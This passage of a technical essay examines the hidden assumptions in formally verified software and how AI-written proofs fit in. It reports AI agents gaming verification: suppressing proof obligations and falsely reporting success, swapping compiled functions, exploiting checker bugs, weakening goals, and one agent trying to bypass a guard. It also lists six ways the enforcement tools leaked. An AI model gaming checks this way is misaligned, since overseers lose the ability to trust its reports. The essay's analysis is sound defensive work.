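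seL4's list of caveats acknowledges this in two words, promising isolation between "adequately configured" components. Whoever designs the product has to work out what is adequate.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, after the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a new data file. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike had not formally verified the software involved, but the incident is a well-known case of a data file bringing down software without any change to the code.

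CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for attacks. It runs inside the Windows kernel, where one bad memory access can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends it files of rules for recognising new attacks, and an interpreter inside Falcon compares these rules with what the computer is doing.

According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the rules for one type of activity had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied the interpreter with only 20 values to compare them with. In earlier files, the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the interpreter never tried to read the 21st value. A rule in the new file had a specific pattern in that field, so the interpreter read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike checked each file with another program before release, but that program was also designed for 21 values, and the new file passed.

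A proof might or might not have prevented this, depending on what it assumed about the files. Here are two theorems that somebody could have tried to prove:

> For every file, the interpreter reads only values 1 to 20.
>
> For every file whose rules use only fields 1 to 20, the interpreter reads only values 1 to 20.

The first theorem was false, so an attempt to prove it would have failed and probably exposed the missing check. The second was true even with the bug present, but relying on it would have required the file checker to enforce its condition, and the file checker had the wrong number. CrowdStrike later added a check to the interpreter itself, which the first theorem requires. When a data file controls what a program does, it seems much safer to prove the program correct for every possible file, including malformed ones.

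### Verifying the configuration too

A configuration is text, so people can prove things about it. But every customer has a different one, and writing a proof by hand for each is impractical. One solution is to prove once that a program sets up any configuration correctly, as seL4's developers have done.

A designer describes the intended objects and rights in a language called capDL, and an initialiser creates the objects and hands out the capabilities at start-up. seL4's overview of its proofs says that the resulting system provably conforms to the description. The list of verified configurations includes this result only for the Sabre Lite. The proof repository describes the theorem as being about the initialiser's specification, so users also have to trust that the initialiser's code matches it. They also rely on the kernel's boot code and on the description being what they want. If the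 description gives the network driver access to the encryption keys, the initialiser will grant that access. Still, a list of rights is easier to review than the start-up code that would otherwise hand them out.

AWS instead analyses each configuration automatically. Its customers write policies that determine who may read or change their data, and a tool called Zelkova translates these policies into logic. Suppose a company wants outsiders to read only files whose names begin with `reports/2026-public`, but its policy lets anyone read files matching `reports/2026*`. Zelkova can ask an SMT solver for a request r such that

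> the policy allows r, and the company's requirement forbids r.

The solver might find an allowed request from an outsider for `reports/2026-salaries`. Once the company narrows the pattern, no such request exists for any possible file name, including names nobody has used yet. AWS uses this kind of analysis to warn customers when their storage is open to the public, and by 2022 it was making about a billion solver queries a day.

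The result assumes that the company has stated its requirement correctly and that AWS's servers interpret policies the same way as Zelkova. It also doesn't cover what an authorised program does with a file after reading it. For Cedar, a newer policy language from AWS, the developers test the second assumption directly. AI Engineer's *World's Fair 2026* (2026) summarises a talk in which Varun Pant of AWS said that about 100 million random tests each night compare the Rust code that customers use with a model written in Lean. These tests could miss a rare disagreement between the two, but few assumptions in this field are tested nearly as much.

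Firewalls are another good candidate, because people easily misjudge how their rules interact. Suppose an office uses network addresses that begin with 10. A packet that arrives from the internet with such a source address must be forged. The firewall's first rule accepts all packets for the web server, and its second drops forged ones. Linux's iptables firewall tries the rules in order, so the first rule accepts a forged packet for the web server before the second can drop it.

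*Iptables-Semantics* (Diekmann and Hupel, 2026) provides a tool that checks whether a firewall blocks forged packets, using algorithms proved correct in Isabelle. It needs only a saved copy of the rules. Because iptables has far more conditions than the tool supports, the underlying logic has a third truth value, "unknown". To check for forged packets safely, the tool must treat a rule with an unknown condition as one that might accept the packet. This can cause false alarms, but it avoids approving a firewall merely because the tool couldn't interpret a rule. The result depends on the accuracy of Diekmann and Hupel's description of iptables.

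Many configuration tools check much less. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a prototype that turns written requests into firewall rules. Only one of its four kinds of check can block a rule. That check rejects rules that are incomplete or that let any source reach any destination. A complete rule that gives a department access to the wrong server could pass.

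The checked rules also have to be the ones in force. *ProcRoute* (2026), which presents a system for controlling which programs may use a private network, tested what happens while an administrator reloads the rules of nftables, the successor to iptables. The test deleted the old rules with one command and loaded the new ones with another. In between, the firewall had no rules and accepted everything. An unauthorised program that kept trying to connect succeeded in 3,085 of 3,485 attempts (88.5%), even though both sets of rules would have blocked it. Administrators can avoid the gap by putting the deletion and the new rules in one file, which nftables applies as a single step.

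## Does it matter that an AI wrote the code and the proof?

The assumptions above apply to any proved program, whoever wrote it. In 2026, AI agents wrote much of the new proved software, including lean-zip and the xv6 proof. An agent here is an AI model that edits files and runs tools over a long task with little supervision.

There is a good argument that AI authorship doesn't matter, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. If the checker is sound and the theorem is the right one, a proof from a careless or dishonest author is as good as an expert's. Ordinary code review does depend on the author, since reviewers look at only some of a program's behaviour and partly rely on the author's competence.

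But the argument covers only the proof. An agent may also write the specification, the contracts for foreign calls, the tests and the code outside the verification boundary. A proof closes neither the requirement gap nor the model gap, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, so a mistake there survives checking. People make such mistakes too, but developers often tell or train agents to get a program past the verifier, and sometimes the easiest way to do that is to weaken what has to be proved.

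### Can an agent fool the checker?

AI agents have become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Lean 4.32.1 (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In September, Lean 4.34.0 (2026) fixed three more, all found through adversarial testing with AI. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an OpenAI agent used one of the three to construct two different proofs of `False`, from which any statement follows.

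One subtle bug involved how Lean's kernel checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. The check never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results and chained them together, so if a equalled b and b equalled c, it treated a and c as equal too, even though a direct check might have rejected them. The result therefore depended on which comparisons came earlier, and a specially built file used this to prove `False`. According to Lean's release notes, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the bug with the company's internal models. The kernel now stores each pair separately.

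The sceptical essay *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that automated proof only moves the problem of trust into the checking software, where the volume of proofs will hide most flaws. The checker does matter more when the AI writing the proof may be looking for holes in it. But bugs in the checker's kernel are easier to recover from than most faults. Once somebody repairs the kernel, a computer can recheck every stored proof, and those that depended on the bug should fail, but rechecking won't expose a wrong specification.

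It is less clear how often models exploit checker bugs without being asked. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether trained models will do this, and one bettor wonders whether OpenAI found all its reported bugs deliberately. There is at least one earlier case. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, that relied on a bug in a Lean search command. The command reported success without producing a theorem that the kernel had properly checked.

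For proofs from possibly dishonest authors, Lean's developers recommend comparator, a separate tool that accepts only a short list of axioms. The bug Hulin found did not affect it. According to later notes from Lean, other kernel bugs could still get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

Models take much cruder shortcuts far more often. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of agents whose solutions to 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another experiment, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. A reviewer doesn't need expertise in kernels to find these shortcuts, but does need to check for them.

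### An AI-written security collection in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) is probably the most informative account of agents writing both code and proofs. Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write cryptographic code, network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, breaks a program down into small statements called *proof obligations*, such as "this index lies inside the array", and passes most of them to SMT solvers.

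Philipp chose the direction and reviewed the results, but AI agents wrote all the code, contracts and proofs. He began with GPT-5.5, then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. GNATprove discharged all 49,280 proof obligations for the 77,700 lines of code.

For most modules, the proofs established only that the code has no run-time errors, meaning no overflows, reads outside an array or use of uninitialised data. The table separates these modules from those proved functionally correct.

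| Module | What GNATprove established | Lines | Obligations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 | Functional correctness | 33,100 for the whole cryptographic library | 34,820 for the whole library |
| Ed25519, ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM, XMSS and LMS | No run-time errors; for LMS, also that a new key's first signature verifies | Same library | Same library |
| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
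| TLS 1.3 and the messaging client | No run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for parsing, no run-time errors for signatures | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| SSH, for remote login | No run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | 1,800 | 5,039 |

A person, rather than an AI, wrote the hash map's code and contracts. The hash map has about 2.8 proof obligations per line, compared with 0.3 for SSH. The difference gives some idea of how much more there is to prove when a program must compute the right result as well as avoid crashing.

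ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For FrodoKEM alone, Philipp compares six hours of supervision with the six weeks that a junior SPARK developer needed for similar work. By that comparison, using the agents took about one-fortieth of the human time, or one-twentieth if review and preparation count. Philipp notes that this is a single comparison.

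### Faults that survived 49,280 obligations

The SSH code contained a good example of a fault that run-time proofs can't see. After two computers agree on a shared secret K, each computes H, a hash of the exchange so far. Each then derives several keys, using a different letter X for each. With ‖ for joining pieces of data end to end, the standard requires the first of these formulas, and the agent wrote the second:

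> HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
>
> HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The transposed version never overflows or reads outside an array, so GNATprove discharged every proof obligation. The opening handshake also succeeded, because it depends on H and not on the derived keys. The mistake appeared when Philipp's setup tested the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first encrypted packet decrypted to the wrong data. As with libcrux's byte-order fault, testing the program against itself would have missed this.

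Published test vectors caught the mistake in the agent's FrodoKEM code. FrodoKEM is an encryption scheme that packs a message into 64 numbers. The smallest version packs two bits into each number, and the larger versions pack three or four. The agent's encoder always packed two, so it passed the official tests for the smallest version and failed those for the larger ones.

Philipp's table lists no functional specification for either FrodoKEM or SSH, although he presents the FrodoKEM fault as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The two cases are evidence against relying on proofs of run-time safety, but they don't show that functional proofs miss such faults. A proof against an accurate formal version of either standard would have failed. Philipp seems to agree, since he asks standards bodies to publish machine-readable specifications. However, an agent might write both the specification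 and the code from the same misreading of the standard.

The agent behaved worst in the first version of ML-KEM. When it couldn't prove some of the obligations, it suppressed them with `pragma Assume`, SPARK's version of a verification bypass, and reported success. Human review caught this. Philipp then added a rule against it to the agent's instructions, and the agent began using another setting, `SPARK_Mode => Off`, to exclude code from verification. Banning that setting completely would be impractical because code that communicates over the network needs it, so instructions and human review remain the only enforcement.

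Agents also wrote tests for the collection. Philipp warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into a program and its tests, and he did not audit the generated tests separately. The test vectors and OpenSSH were useful because other people had produced them.

### What people still review in SymCrypt

Microsoft divided the labour more carefully in its work on SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports proofs of functional correctness for 16,700 lines of Rust, including SHA-3 and ML-KEM. The Lean development has 237,000 lines, including about 125,000 lines of proofs written by AI agents. Some of the Rust is experimental and does not ship with SymCrypt.

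The researchers list what they trust. They assume that the formal specifications match the published standards and that callers respect the preconditions. They also trust the Rust compiler, Lean's kernel, and Charon and Aeneas, the two tools that translate Rust into Lean. Two of the proof commands run compiled code, so the researchers have to trust Lean's compiler too. They also trust their descriptions of certain library functions and processor instructions. They don't prove anything about timing.

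The agents' proofs are not on the list, because Lean checks them. If an agent invents a false lemma, Lean will reject any proof of it. If the agent proves a true but useless lemma, the main theorem remains unproved. Either mistake wastes computer time without making a false result look true. But Lean can't detect a wrong specification, because it uses the specification as the definition of correct behaviour. People therefore have to read the 308 lines that specify ML-KEM and the theorem statements for its public functions, but can skip more than 25,000 lines of proof.

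Models of the hardware need the same attention. Fast cryptographic code uses *intrinsics*, functions that each stand for a particular processor instruction. For verification, the researchers replace them with 133 models, of which 122 are transcribed from the manufacturers' manuals into ordinary Rust and 11 are described with Lean axioms. If an agent stuck on a proof about AES could edit the axiom for the AES instruction, it could add the fact the proof was missing. The researchers therefore developed the models separately from the code that uses them, reviewed them against the manuals, and tested the Rust ones against real processors.

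During proof work, agents need a person's approval to change specifications, axioms or the program. This restriction is necessary because, the researchers report, models still try to "cheat" by using unsound assumptions or weakening goals.

SymCrypt also offers a useful comparison with Philipp's FrodoKEM, because here the agents proved functional correctness. One function in the Rust code compares two arrays without branching on their secret contents. It combines all the differences into a 16-bit number, `diff`, which is zero if the arrays are equal. The result should be 255 for equal arrays and 0 otherwise, and the code computed it like this:

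```rust
((diff as u32).wrapping_sub(1) >> 8) as u8   // should shift by 16
```

If `diff` is 0, subtracting 1 wraps around to 32 ones, and the function correctly returns 255. But if `diff` is 65,535, the subtraction gives 65,534, and shifting that right by 8 also gives 255. The function then treats different arrays as equal, and decryption can return a value that depends on the secret when it should have rejected the message. The code never crashes, so a proof that it has no run-time errors would have succeeded. The proof that the comparison meets its one-line functional specification succeeded only after somebody corrected the shift.

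Agents have also made this kind of proof much faster and cheaper. One part of ML-KEM originally took the researchers about six months. By September 2026, an agent could specify, implement and verify an additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The researchers put the average cost of verification at a few dollars per line of Rust.

### Trusting neither the agents nor the solver

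Philipp's next project tried to enforce such precautions with software. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes the tools, published in November, for accepting work from agents that may be wrong or gaming their objective. Agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no person reviewed either. People decided what to build and reviewed the specifications.

The design also removes trust from the solver. Verus accepts a function when the SMT solver z3 answers that no counterexample exists. If z3 did find a counterexample, anyone could check it, but there is nothing to inspect in a plain "none exists". Philipp's agents modified z3 to write a *certificate*, a list of small steps that justify the answer. Take four conditions on two statements x and y:

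1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Conditions 1 and 2 together force x to be true. Condition 3 then forces y to be true and condition 4 forces it to be false, so no solution exists. A certificate lists the conditions to combine at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them and can be small enough to verify. Agents built two verified checkers for most kinds of certificate, one in Isabelle and one in Rust with Verus.

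The tools freeze each specification after review, so an agent working on the implementation can't change it. A separate agent reruns every check from a clean copy, because an agent's report on its own work doesn't count as evidence. Each product comes with a *trust manifest*, a list of everything its proof still relies on, including every verification bypass and unverified parser. Another tool compares the list of bypasses with the code and fails if they differ.

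The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries that Verus made for 20 Rust packages, in about the time Verus itself took. Two checkers both accepted 3,710, and a separate Isabelle checker handled the other 16, which involved arithmetic on individual bits. The tools also verified the final step of Verus's translation from program to query. However, about 95% of the queries came from the verified checkers themselves and the rest from small examples, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other people's code.

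The caution about solvers and checkers seems justified. Philipp found in tests that drat-trim, a widely used proof checker, read the number −010 as octal, which made it −8, so it accepted a proof that a solvable problem had no solution. z3 also gave wrong answers to some problems about finite sets, though Verus never sends it such problems.

Philipp then planted defects to see which would get through. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools that enforce the rules leaked in six places:

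- An agent could not change a frozen specification with its editing tools, but could do so with ordinary shell commands.
- The scanner for bypasses skipped files with unfamiliar extensions, even when the compiler included them in the program.
- The scanner read one line at a time and missed a marker split across two lines.
- Nothing rejected tests that could never fail. All seven that Philipp planted passed.
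- The check of Verus's translation was optional, and ran only because the agents had instructions to run it.
- The routine that prints the verdict was unproved, and a small change made it print "verified" for a rejected proof.

The project fixed all six, and the planted defects no longer get through. But the fixes recognise particular patterns, and the guards still run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. During a legitimate cleanup, one agent tried to get around a guard with a low-level command, and another layer of protection stopped it.

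The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether their work was right. The formal description of Verus's intermediate language failed four of its six independent reviews, although the agents' validation tool had reported complete success every time. The agents' original tests for one parser missed 15 of 18 planted errors.

Reviewers still have to trust Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, some parsers, the output routines, the rule-enforcing tools and most of Verus's translation from Rust. Philipp knows of three bugs in that translation that let Verus accept a false statement. Reviewers also have to trust their own reading of about 2,500 lines of Isabelle specifications and a Verus copy of similar length. Nearly all the agents were the same Claude model, so a reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent whose work it reviews. A hostile author would have the most opportunity to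 do harm in the parts the proof does not cover.

### Can agents verify a whole repository?

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 software repositories into Lean from other languages and tested whether AI agents could write both the code and the proofs. The agents received the functions' types and a total of 2,705 specifications, and had 90 minutes per repository. The best of the four configurations, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, finished 27 repositories and proved 87.3% of the specifications. No configuration finished the hardest ten, even when it only had to prove existing code correct.

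One of those ten was a smart contract, a program that manages money on a blockchain. Every configuration proved the same 17 specifications, each about a single call to the contract, and failed to prove the same six, which were about arbitrarily long sequences of events. Proofs about such sequences need an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step, and the agents didn't find one.

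These results probably understate what agents can do now. The SymCrypt researchers tried the newer Claude Opus 5 on seven hard proofs, and it completed each in a single session, about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8, one of the models in Vero.

Some of the agents' successful programs are also too slow for most practical uses. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and its original code uses a fast but complicated method. Three of the configurations replaced this with a program that tries every possible assignment, which is much easier to prove correct. It meets every specification because none of them sets a speed requirement, but with 15 workers and 15 jobs it has about 1.3 trillion assignments to try.

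An agent cheated more seriously on a shortest-path problem while Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark. It defined the function, in effect, as "the lowest cost, if one exists", which made the proofs of optimality trivial. It then attached an instruction that made Lean's compiler substitute a different function. The substitute gave the right answer on all 20,440 graphs in a test, but the proofs were about the original function, which never ran. Vero's grader now rejects any submission that uses this instruction in its program code.

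Graders don't always agree on what counts as a shortcut. Vero rejected many results because they used `native_decide`, which runs compiled code instead of having the kernel check every step. The SymCrypt researchers accept that command and list it among their assumptions. Either policy is reasonable as long as users can tell which one a project followed.

Developers can also build these checks into training. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a system that rewards a model when the verifier accepts its program. Before giving the reward, the system compares the submitted specification with the original and searches the proof for bypasses. Without those checks, training could reward the behaviour Philipp saw in ML-KEM.

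People who review specifications also miss errors. Ye and colleagues had reviewed theirs by hand, but agents helped them find 38 defective ones in nine of the repositories. For example, one specification for decoding Base64 text required the program to accept the character "=" as padding, while another required the program to reject it. An agent proved in a few lines that no program could do both.

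### Do cheap proofs push faults into unproved code?

If a proof removes faults from one part of a program, a larger share of the remaining faults will be elsewhere. Suppose a program has 100 faults, 60 of them in code that agents then fix and prove correct. The unproved code's share of the faults rises from 40% to 100%, even though it has the same 40 faults as before and users are better off.

Easily produced proofs would do harm if they led people to review the unproved code less carefully or to generate much more of it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens, but Philipp's collection is some cause for concern. It contains 25,500 lines of protocol and messaging code with no proof that the protocols work correctly, and agents produced several modules in a single, largely unattended run. A reader who saw only the total of 49,280 obligations could easily think this code is much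 better verified than it is.

On the other hand, agents make it affordable to prove code that people used to leave out. Many of the faults in libcrux were in unproved code that joined verified routines. In SymCrypt, the specification of ML-KEM refers directly to the specification of SHA-3, so the proof also covers the connection between them. In Philipp's zero-trust project, the Rust checkers could pass verification even if someone swapped the code for "accepted" and "rejected". The agents extended the proofs to cover that choice, and verification then caught all 23 planted errors of this kind. People could have written these proofs too, but few projects would have paid for them.

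Specifications are harder to automate than code and proofs. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents improve at code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning an informal request into the right formal specification. It tests agents on this task by making their specifications executable and running them on examples. This can expose a specification that rejects a correct answer or allows a wrong one, but only if the examples include such a case.

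Proofs that are easy to produce will therefore probably extend furthest where a precise standard already exists, as in cryptography and file formats. In most other software, the only full description of what users want is in their heads. Philipp's messaging client has a keyboard-driven form with a proof that it has no run-time errors, but a person still had to judge whether the interface was smooth and looked acceptable.

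## How do the assumptions hold up over years of use on many machines?

People may judge an interface or review a specification only once, before release, and the program may then run for years. A proof that the program meets its specification under some model of its environment will still be valid in ten years, but the model describes the environment as it was when somebody wrote the model, and that environment changes.

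Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program for a graphics processor that passes every check and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with less memory, causing it to run out and fail. If the program had a proof, rerunning the proof after the update would not reveal the problem, because the model in the project's files would still list the old amount.

Some assumptions fail because a machine has been on for too long. A 32-bit count of the milliseconds since start-up wraps around to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or 49.7 days. A proof about a program that uses this count may have to assume that the machine restarts before then. The assumption can hold for years at a company that restarts its servers every month to install updates, then fail soon after the company starts updating them without restarting.

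### When to check again

Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the evidence and assumptions behind a program, who is responsible for them, and what would invalidate them. For a verified program, these events seem the most important:

| What changes | Event that should trigger a new check | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | A new version or different settings | That the new binary matches the source, and that code handling secrets is still constant-time |
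| Processor | A move to a new model or type of machine | Which version of each routine the new chip runs, and whether the hardware model fits it |
| Libraries, runtime and operating system | Any update, including a security patch | The contracts that the proof assumes for them |
| Callers | A new program calls the code, or an existing caller changes | The preconditions at each call |
| Workload | Sizes, rates or running times approach a limit in the proof | Whether the limit is still high enough |
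| Policies | A new law, standard, company rule or access policy | The specification and the configuration |
| The code itself | Every edit, by a person or an AI | All the proofs, and any change to specifications or bypasses |

A routine compiler upgrade is easy to overlook, but it could introduce a leak into code that nobody has edited. Whether HACL*'s binaries leaked a secret bit depended partly on the version of LLVM.

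Growth in the workload is harder to catch because it happens gradually. A queue that never held more than 1,000 items in testing may hold 100,000 five years later. Somebody has to choose a warning level well below the limit the proof assumes and make the program report when the queue reaches that level.

AI agents can edit a verified module many times a day, and some weaken specifications or add bypasses. After each edit, someone other than the agent should compare the specifications and bypasses with those in the previous version. This is much easier if every release comes with a trust manifest.

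### A fault that strikes once in a trillion calls

If a fault occurs on average once in 10¹² calls, a desktop program that makes 1,000 calls a day would encounter it about once every 2.7 million years. A service that handles 10⁹ calls a second would encounter it about every 17 minutes.

Testing before release would probably miss it. In 10⁸ independent test runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

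> 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10⁸) ≈ 10⁸ × 10⁻¹² = 1 in 10,000.

It would take about 3 × 10¹² runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The same calculation shows how much a test without failures establishes. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This equals 5% when pn is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*:

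> If n independent runs produce no failures, then p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

At any higher rate, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. For 10⁸ runs, roughly the size of the fuzzing campaign on lean-zip, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per run. That is excellent for a program on one person's computer, but it would allow up to 30 failures a second in the large service, which does 10⁹ runs a second.

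If a test covers all of a service's live traffic for T days without a failure, the upper bound on the service's failure rate is about three failures per T days. This holds however busy the service is, because handling more calls per day lowers the bound on failures per call in the same proportion. A month without a failure therefore supports a bound of about one failure every ten days.

The rule requires that the runs be independent and that their inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in actual use. Fuzzing usually meets neither condition, because a fuzzer bases new inputs on earlier ones and deliberately produces strange files. That makes it better at finding bugs, but its results are little help in estimating how often ordinary users will see a failure.

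### AWS's authorization engine

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how AWS replaced its authorization engine, the code that determines whether a customer's policies permit a request. More than 200 AWS services use the engine, and together they call it a billion times a second. In October 2024, AWS put the rate at over 1.2 billion calls a second. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a trillion calls would appear about every 14 minutes.

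The old engine was written in Java and had been in use for about a decade. Its developers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complex change was safe. Over four years, they wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language designed for proof, and proved that it matches a formal specification. They also wrote a compiler that turns the Dafny code into readable Java, so that experts on the old engine could review the result. The new engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny implementation, 11,570 lines of specification and proof, and 1,557 lines of assumed contracts for Java's libraries.

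Customers relied on what the old engine did, including details that its documentation left out. The team therefore made the specification executable and compared it with the old engine on generated inputs, which exposed 13 differences. The engine denies almost any random request immediately, without running most of its code, so the developers had to write generators that produced matching policies and requests.

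Throughout 2023, the team ran the new engine as a *shadow* that received real requests and computed its own answers, while only the old engine's answers were used. The team gradually increased the shadow's share of requests from 0.1% to 100%. Testing eight versions this way exposed seven mismatches, all caused by an inaccurate or incomplete specification and not by the proofs or tools.

One mismatch arose because the developers had dropped milliseconds from times to keep the specification simple, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud. Suppose a policy allows requests before 12:00:00.500, and one arrives at 12:00:00.200. The old engine allows it. Without milliseconds, both times become 12:00:00, so the new engine refuses the request because 12:00:00 is not before 12:00:00.

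The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ production samples. By the rule of three, the two engines should disagree on fewer than 3 in 10¹⁵ requests. At a billion requests a second, they could still disagree about once every four days. This bound is probably too optimistic, because real requests are not independent. A program that reads the same file every second sends nearly the same request each time, so the samples must have contained far fewer than 10¹⁵ different cases.

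But the proof also covers requests that nobody has sent yet, so the team needed the comparison only to check the parts that the proof assumes are correct: the specification, the new compiler and the library contracts. Each method covers a weakness of the other, and together they provide some of the best evidence available for any deployed verified program. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both engines make, although the aim was to preserve the old behaviour.

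AWS launched the new engine in early 2024 without incident, and it was about three times as fast as the old one. The old engine then ran as the shadow for a month, and the team switched it off after finding no differences between the two.

### Keeping the proofs current

Developers now make changes in Dafny, rerun the proofs, and compile the result to Java. An optimisation must meet the existing specification. For a new feature, they first prove that the new specification is backward compatible with the old one, then prove that the code meets the new specification.

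Most changes to the verified code or its environment broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. Often the theorem was still true, but the SMT solver that Dafny relies on no longer found a proof, because even a small, unrelated change can send the solver's search in a different direction. Researchers call such proofs *brittle*.

Chakarov and colleagues look for brittle proofs before they break. They run the solver on the same proof with different random seeds, then score the proof by dividing the standard deviation of the solver's effort by its average. A proof that takes 90, 100 and 110 units of effort scores 10%. One that takes 20, 100 and 180 has the same average but scores 80%, and is much more likely to fail after the next change. Reviewers see these scores with each proposed change, and the system blocks changes that make the proofs much less stable.

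The team also rewrote the worst proofs to leave less work for the solver. In the module that processes text, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100, but the effort needed for the brittle parts fell about a hundredfold. Across the project, the number of brittle proof conditions fell from 41 to 4. The extra lines are worth writing because they let the team release a fix without a two-week delay, particularly now that AI agents can write many of those lines.

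### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The rule of three does not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs, because a failure rate depends on the inputs as well as on the program. If one input in 10¹⁸ causes a failure, ordinary users may never send it, but an attacker who knows it can send it every time.

A vulnerability in Java shows how large the difference can be. On November 17, 2026, the security group Calif published details of Java4Shell, a flaw in OpenJDK, the free runtime that much of the world's Java software uses. Otto (2026) explains in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that the flaw is in a routine that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. OpenJDK has a faster version of this routine for processors with AVX-512, a set of SIMD instructions. If the text consists of 64 copies of the letter A followed by an equals sign, the fast version miscalculates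 a length and writes 64 bytes into an area that may have room for only 50.

Base64 uses 64 symbols and the equals sign, so there are 65⁶⁵, or about 10¹¹⁸, possible strings of that length. Random testing would almost never produce the one that Calif found. Arm processors don't run the faulty version, so tests on them could not have revealed the fault. Even a test with the right input might have passed, because the decoder damages memory and then correctly rejects the text as invalid. The damage usually crashes the program, but Calif showed that an attacker who carefully arranges the surrounding memory can take control of the server.

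A proof that the routine never writes outside its buffer would have covered all 10¹¹⁸ strings. For a component that handles input from strangers, many successful tests are therefore a poor substitute for a proof or a check on every write. Fuzzing falls in between because it looks for unusual inputs, as an attacker would, but a campaign that finds nothing gives no numerical bound on what an attacker could find.

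### A thousand proofs on one runtime

Suppose a company runs 1,000 programs, each with its own proof, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the company should expect about one serious failure a year. The chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

Now suppose the programs have no faults of their own but share a runtime, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a serious failure that brings them all down. The expected number of program failures is still one a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 there are none. This company will probably have a perfect record for decades, so its managers could easily conclude that it is the safer of the two. Proving each program correct separately does not reduce the shared risk.

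Java4Shell was close to this second case. Calif reported that attackers without an account could run their own code in several widely used products, including the login system Keycloak and the project-management tool Jira. Attackers with an account could do the same in others, such as the search engine Elasticsearch. These products do very different jobs but share a runtime. Attackers had to prepare separately for each product, so no single attack worked on all of them. Nobody had reported a real attack when the details came out.

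Owners may not know that they depend on the shared part. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA asked organisations to look for copies of Java bundled inside other companies' products.

AWS's authorization engine also runs on Java, and its proof takes the behaviour of Java's libraries as given. AWS's services use the engine as part of a software development kit. If an attacker corrupted the memory of a service that had the engine loaded, the proof would no longer apply to that service, even if the flaw that allowed the attack was in a part of Java the engine never uses.

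Sharing components also has an advantage, since one repair protects every program that installs it. One proof can likewise benefit every program that uses the component, which makes shared components good candidates for verification. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes what is probably the largest verification campaign so far for a software library, and nearly every Rust program stands to benefit from it.

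### Cheaper attacks and faster patches

An unproved component can contain a serious flaw for years without causing harm if nobody looks for it. In 2026, AI made searching for such flaws much cheaper. A researcher at Calif used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to find Java4Shell in about an hour and had a working attack two hours later. The model fees came to less than $200.

Other searches have been much broader. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's technical account, more than 99% were still unpatched at the time. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count by The Register in which publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for the year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for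 2025.

These searches make a long record without attacks less reassuring. A shim that nobody has broken in ten years has been tested to some extent, but only by people with limited time who mostly had easier targets. Over the next ten years, an attacker who learns that a program's core has a correctness proof will probably direct an AI agent at the wrappers, the runtime and the processor-specific code instead.

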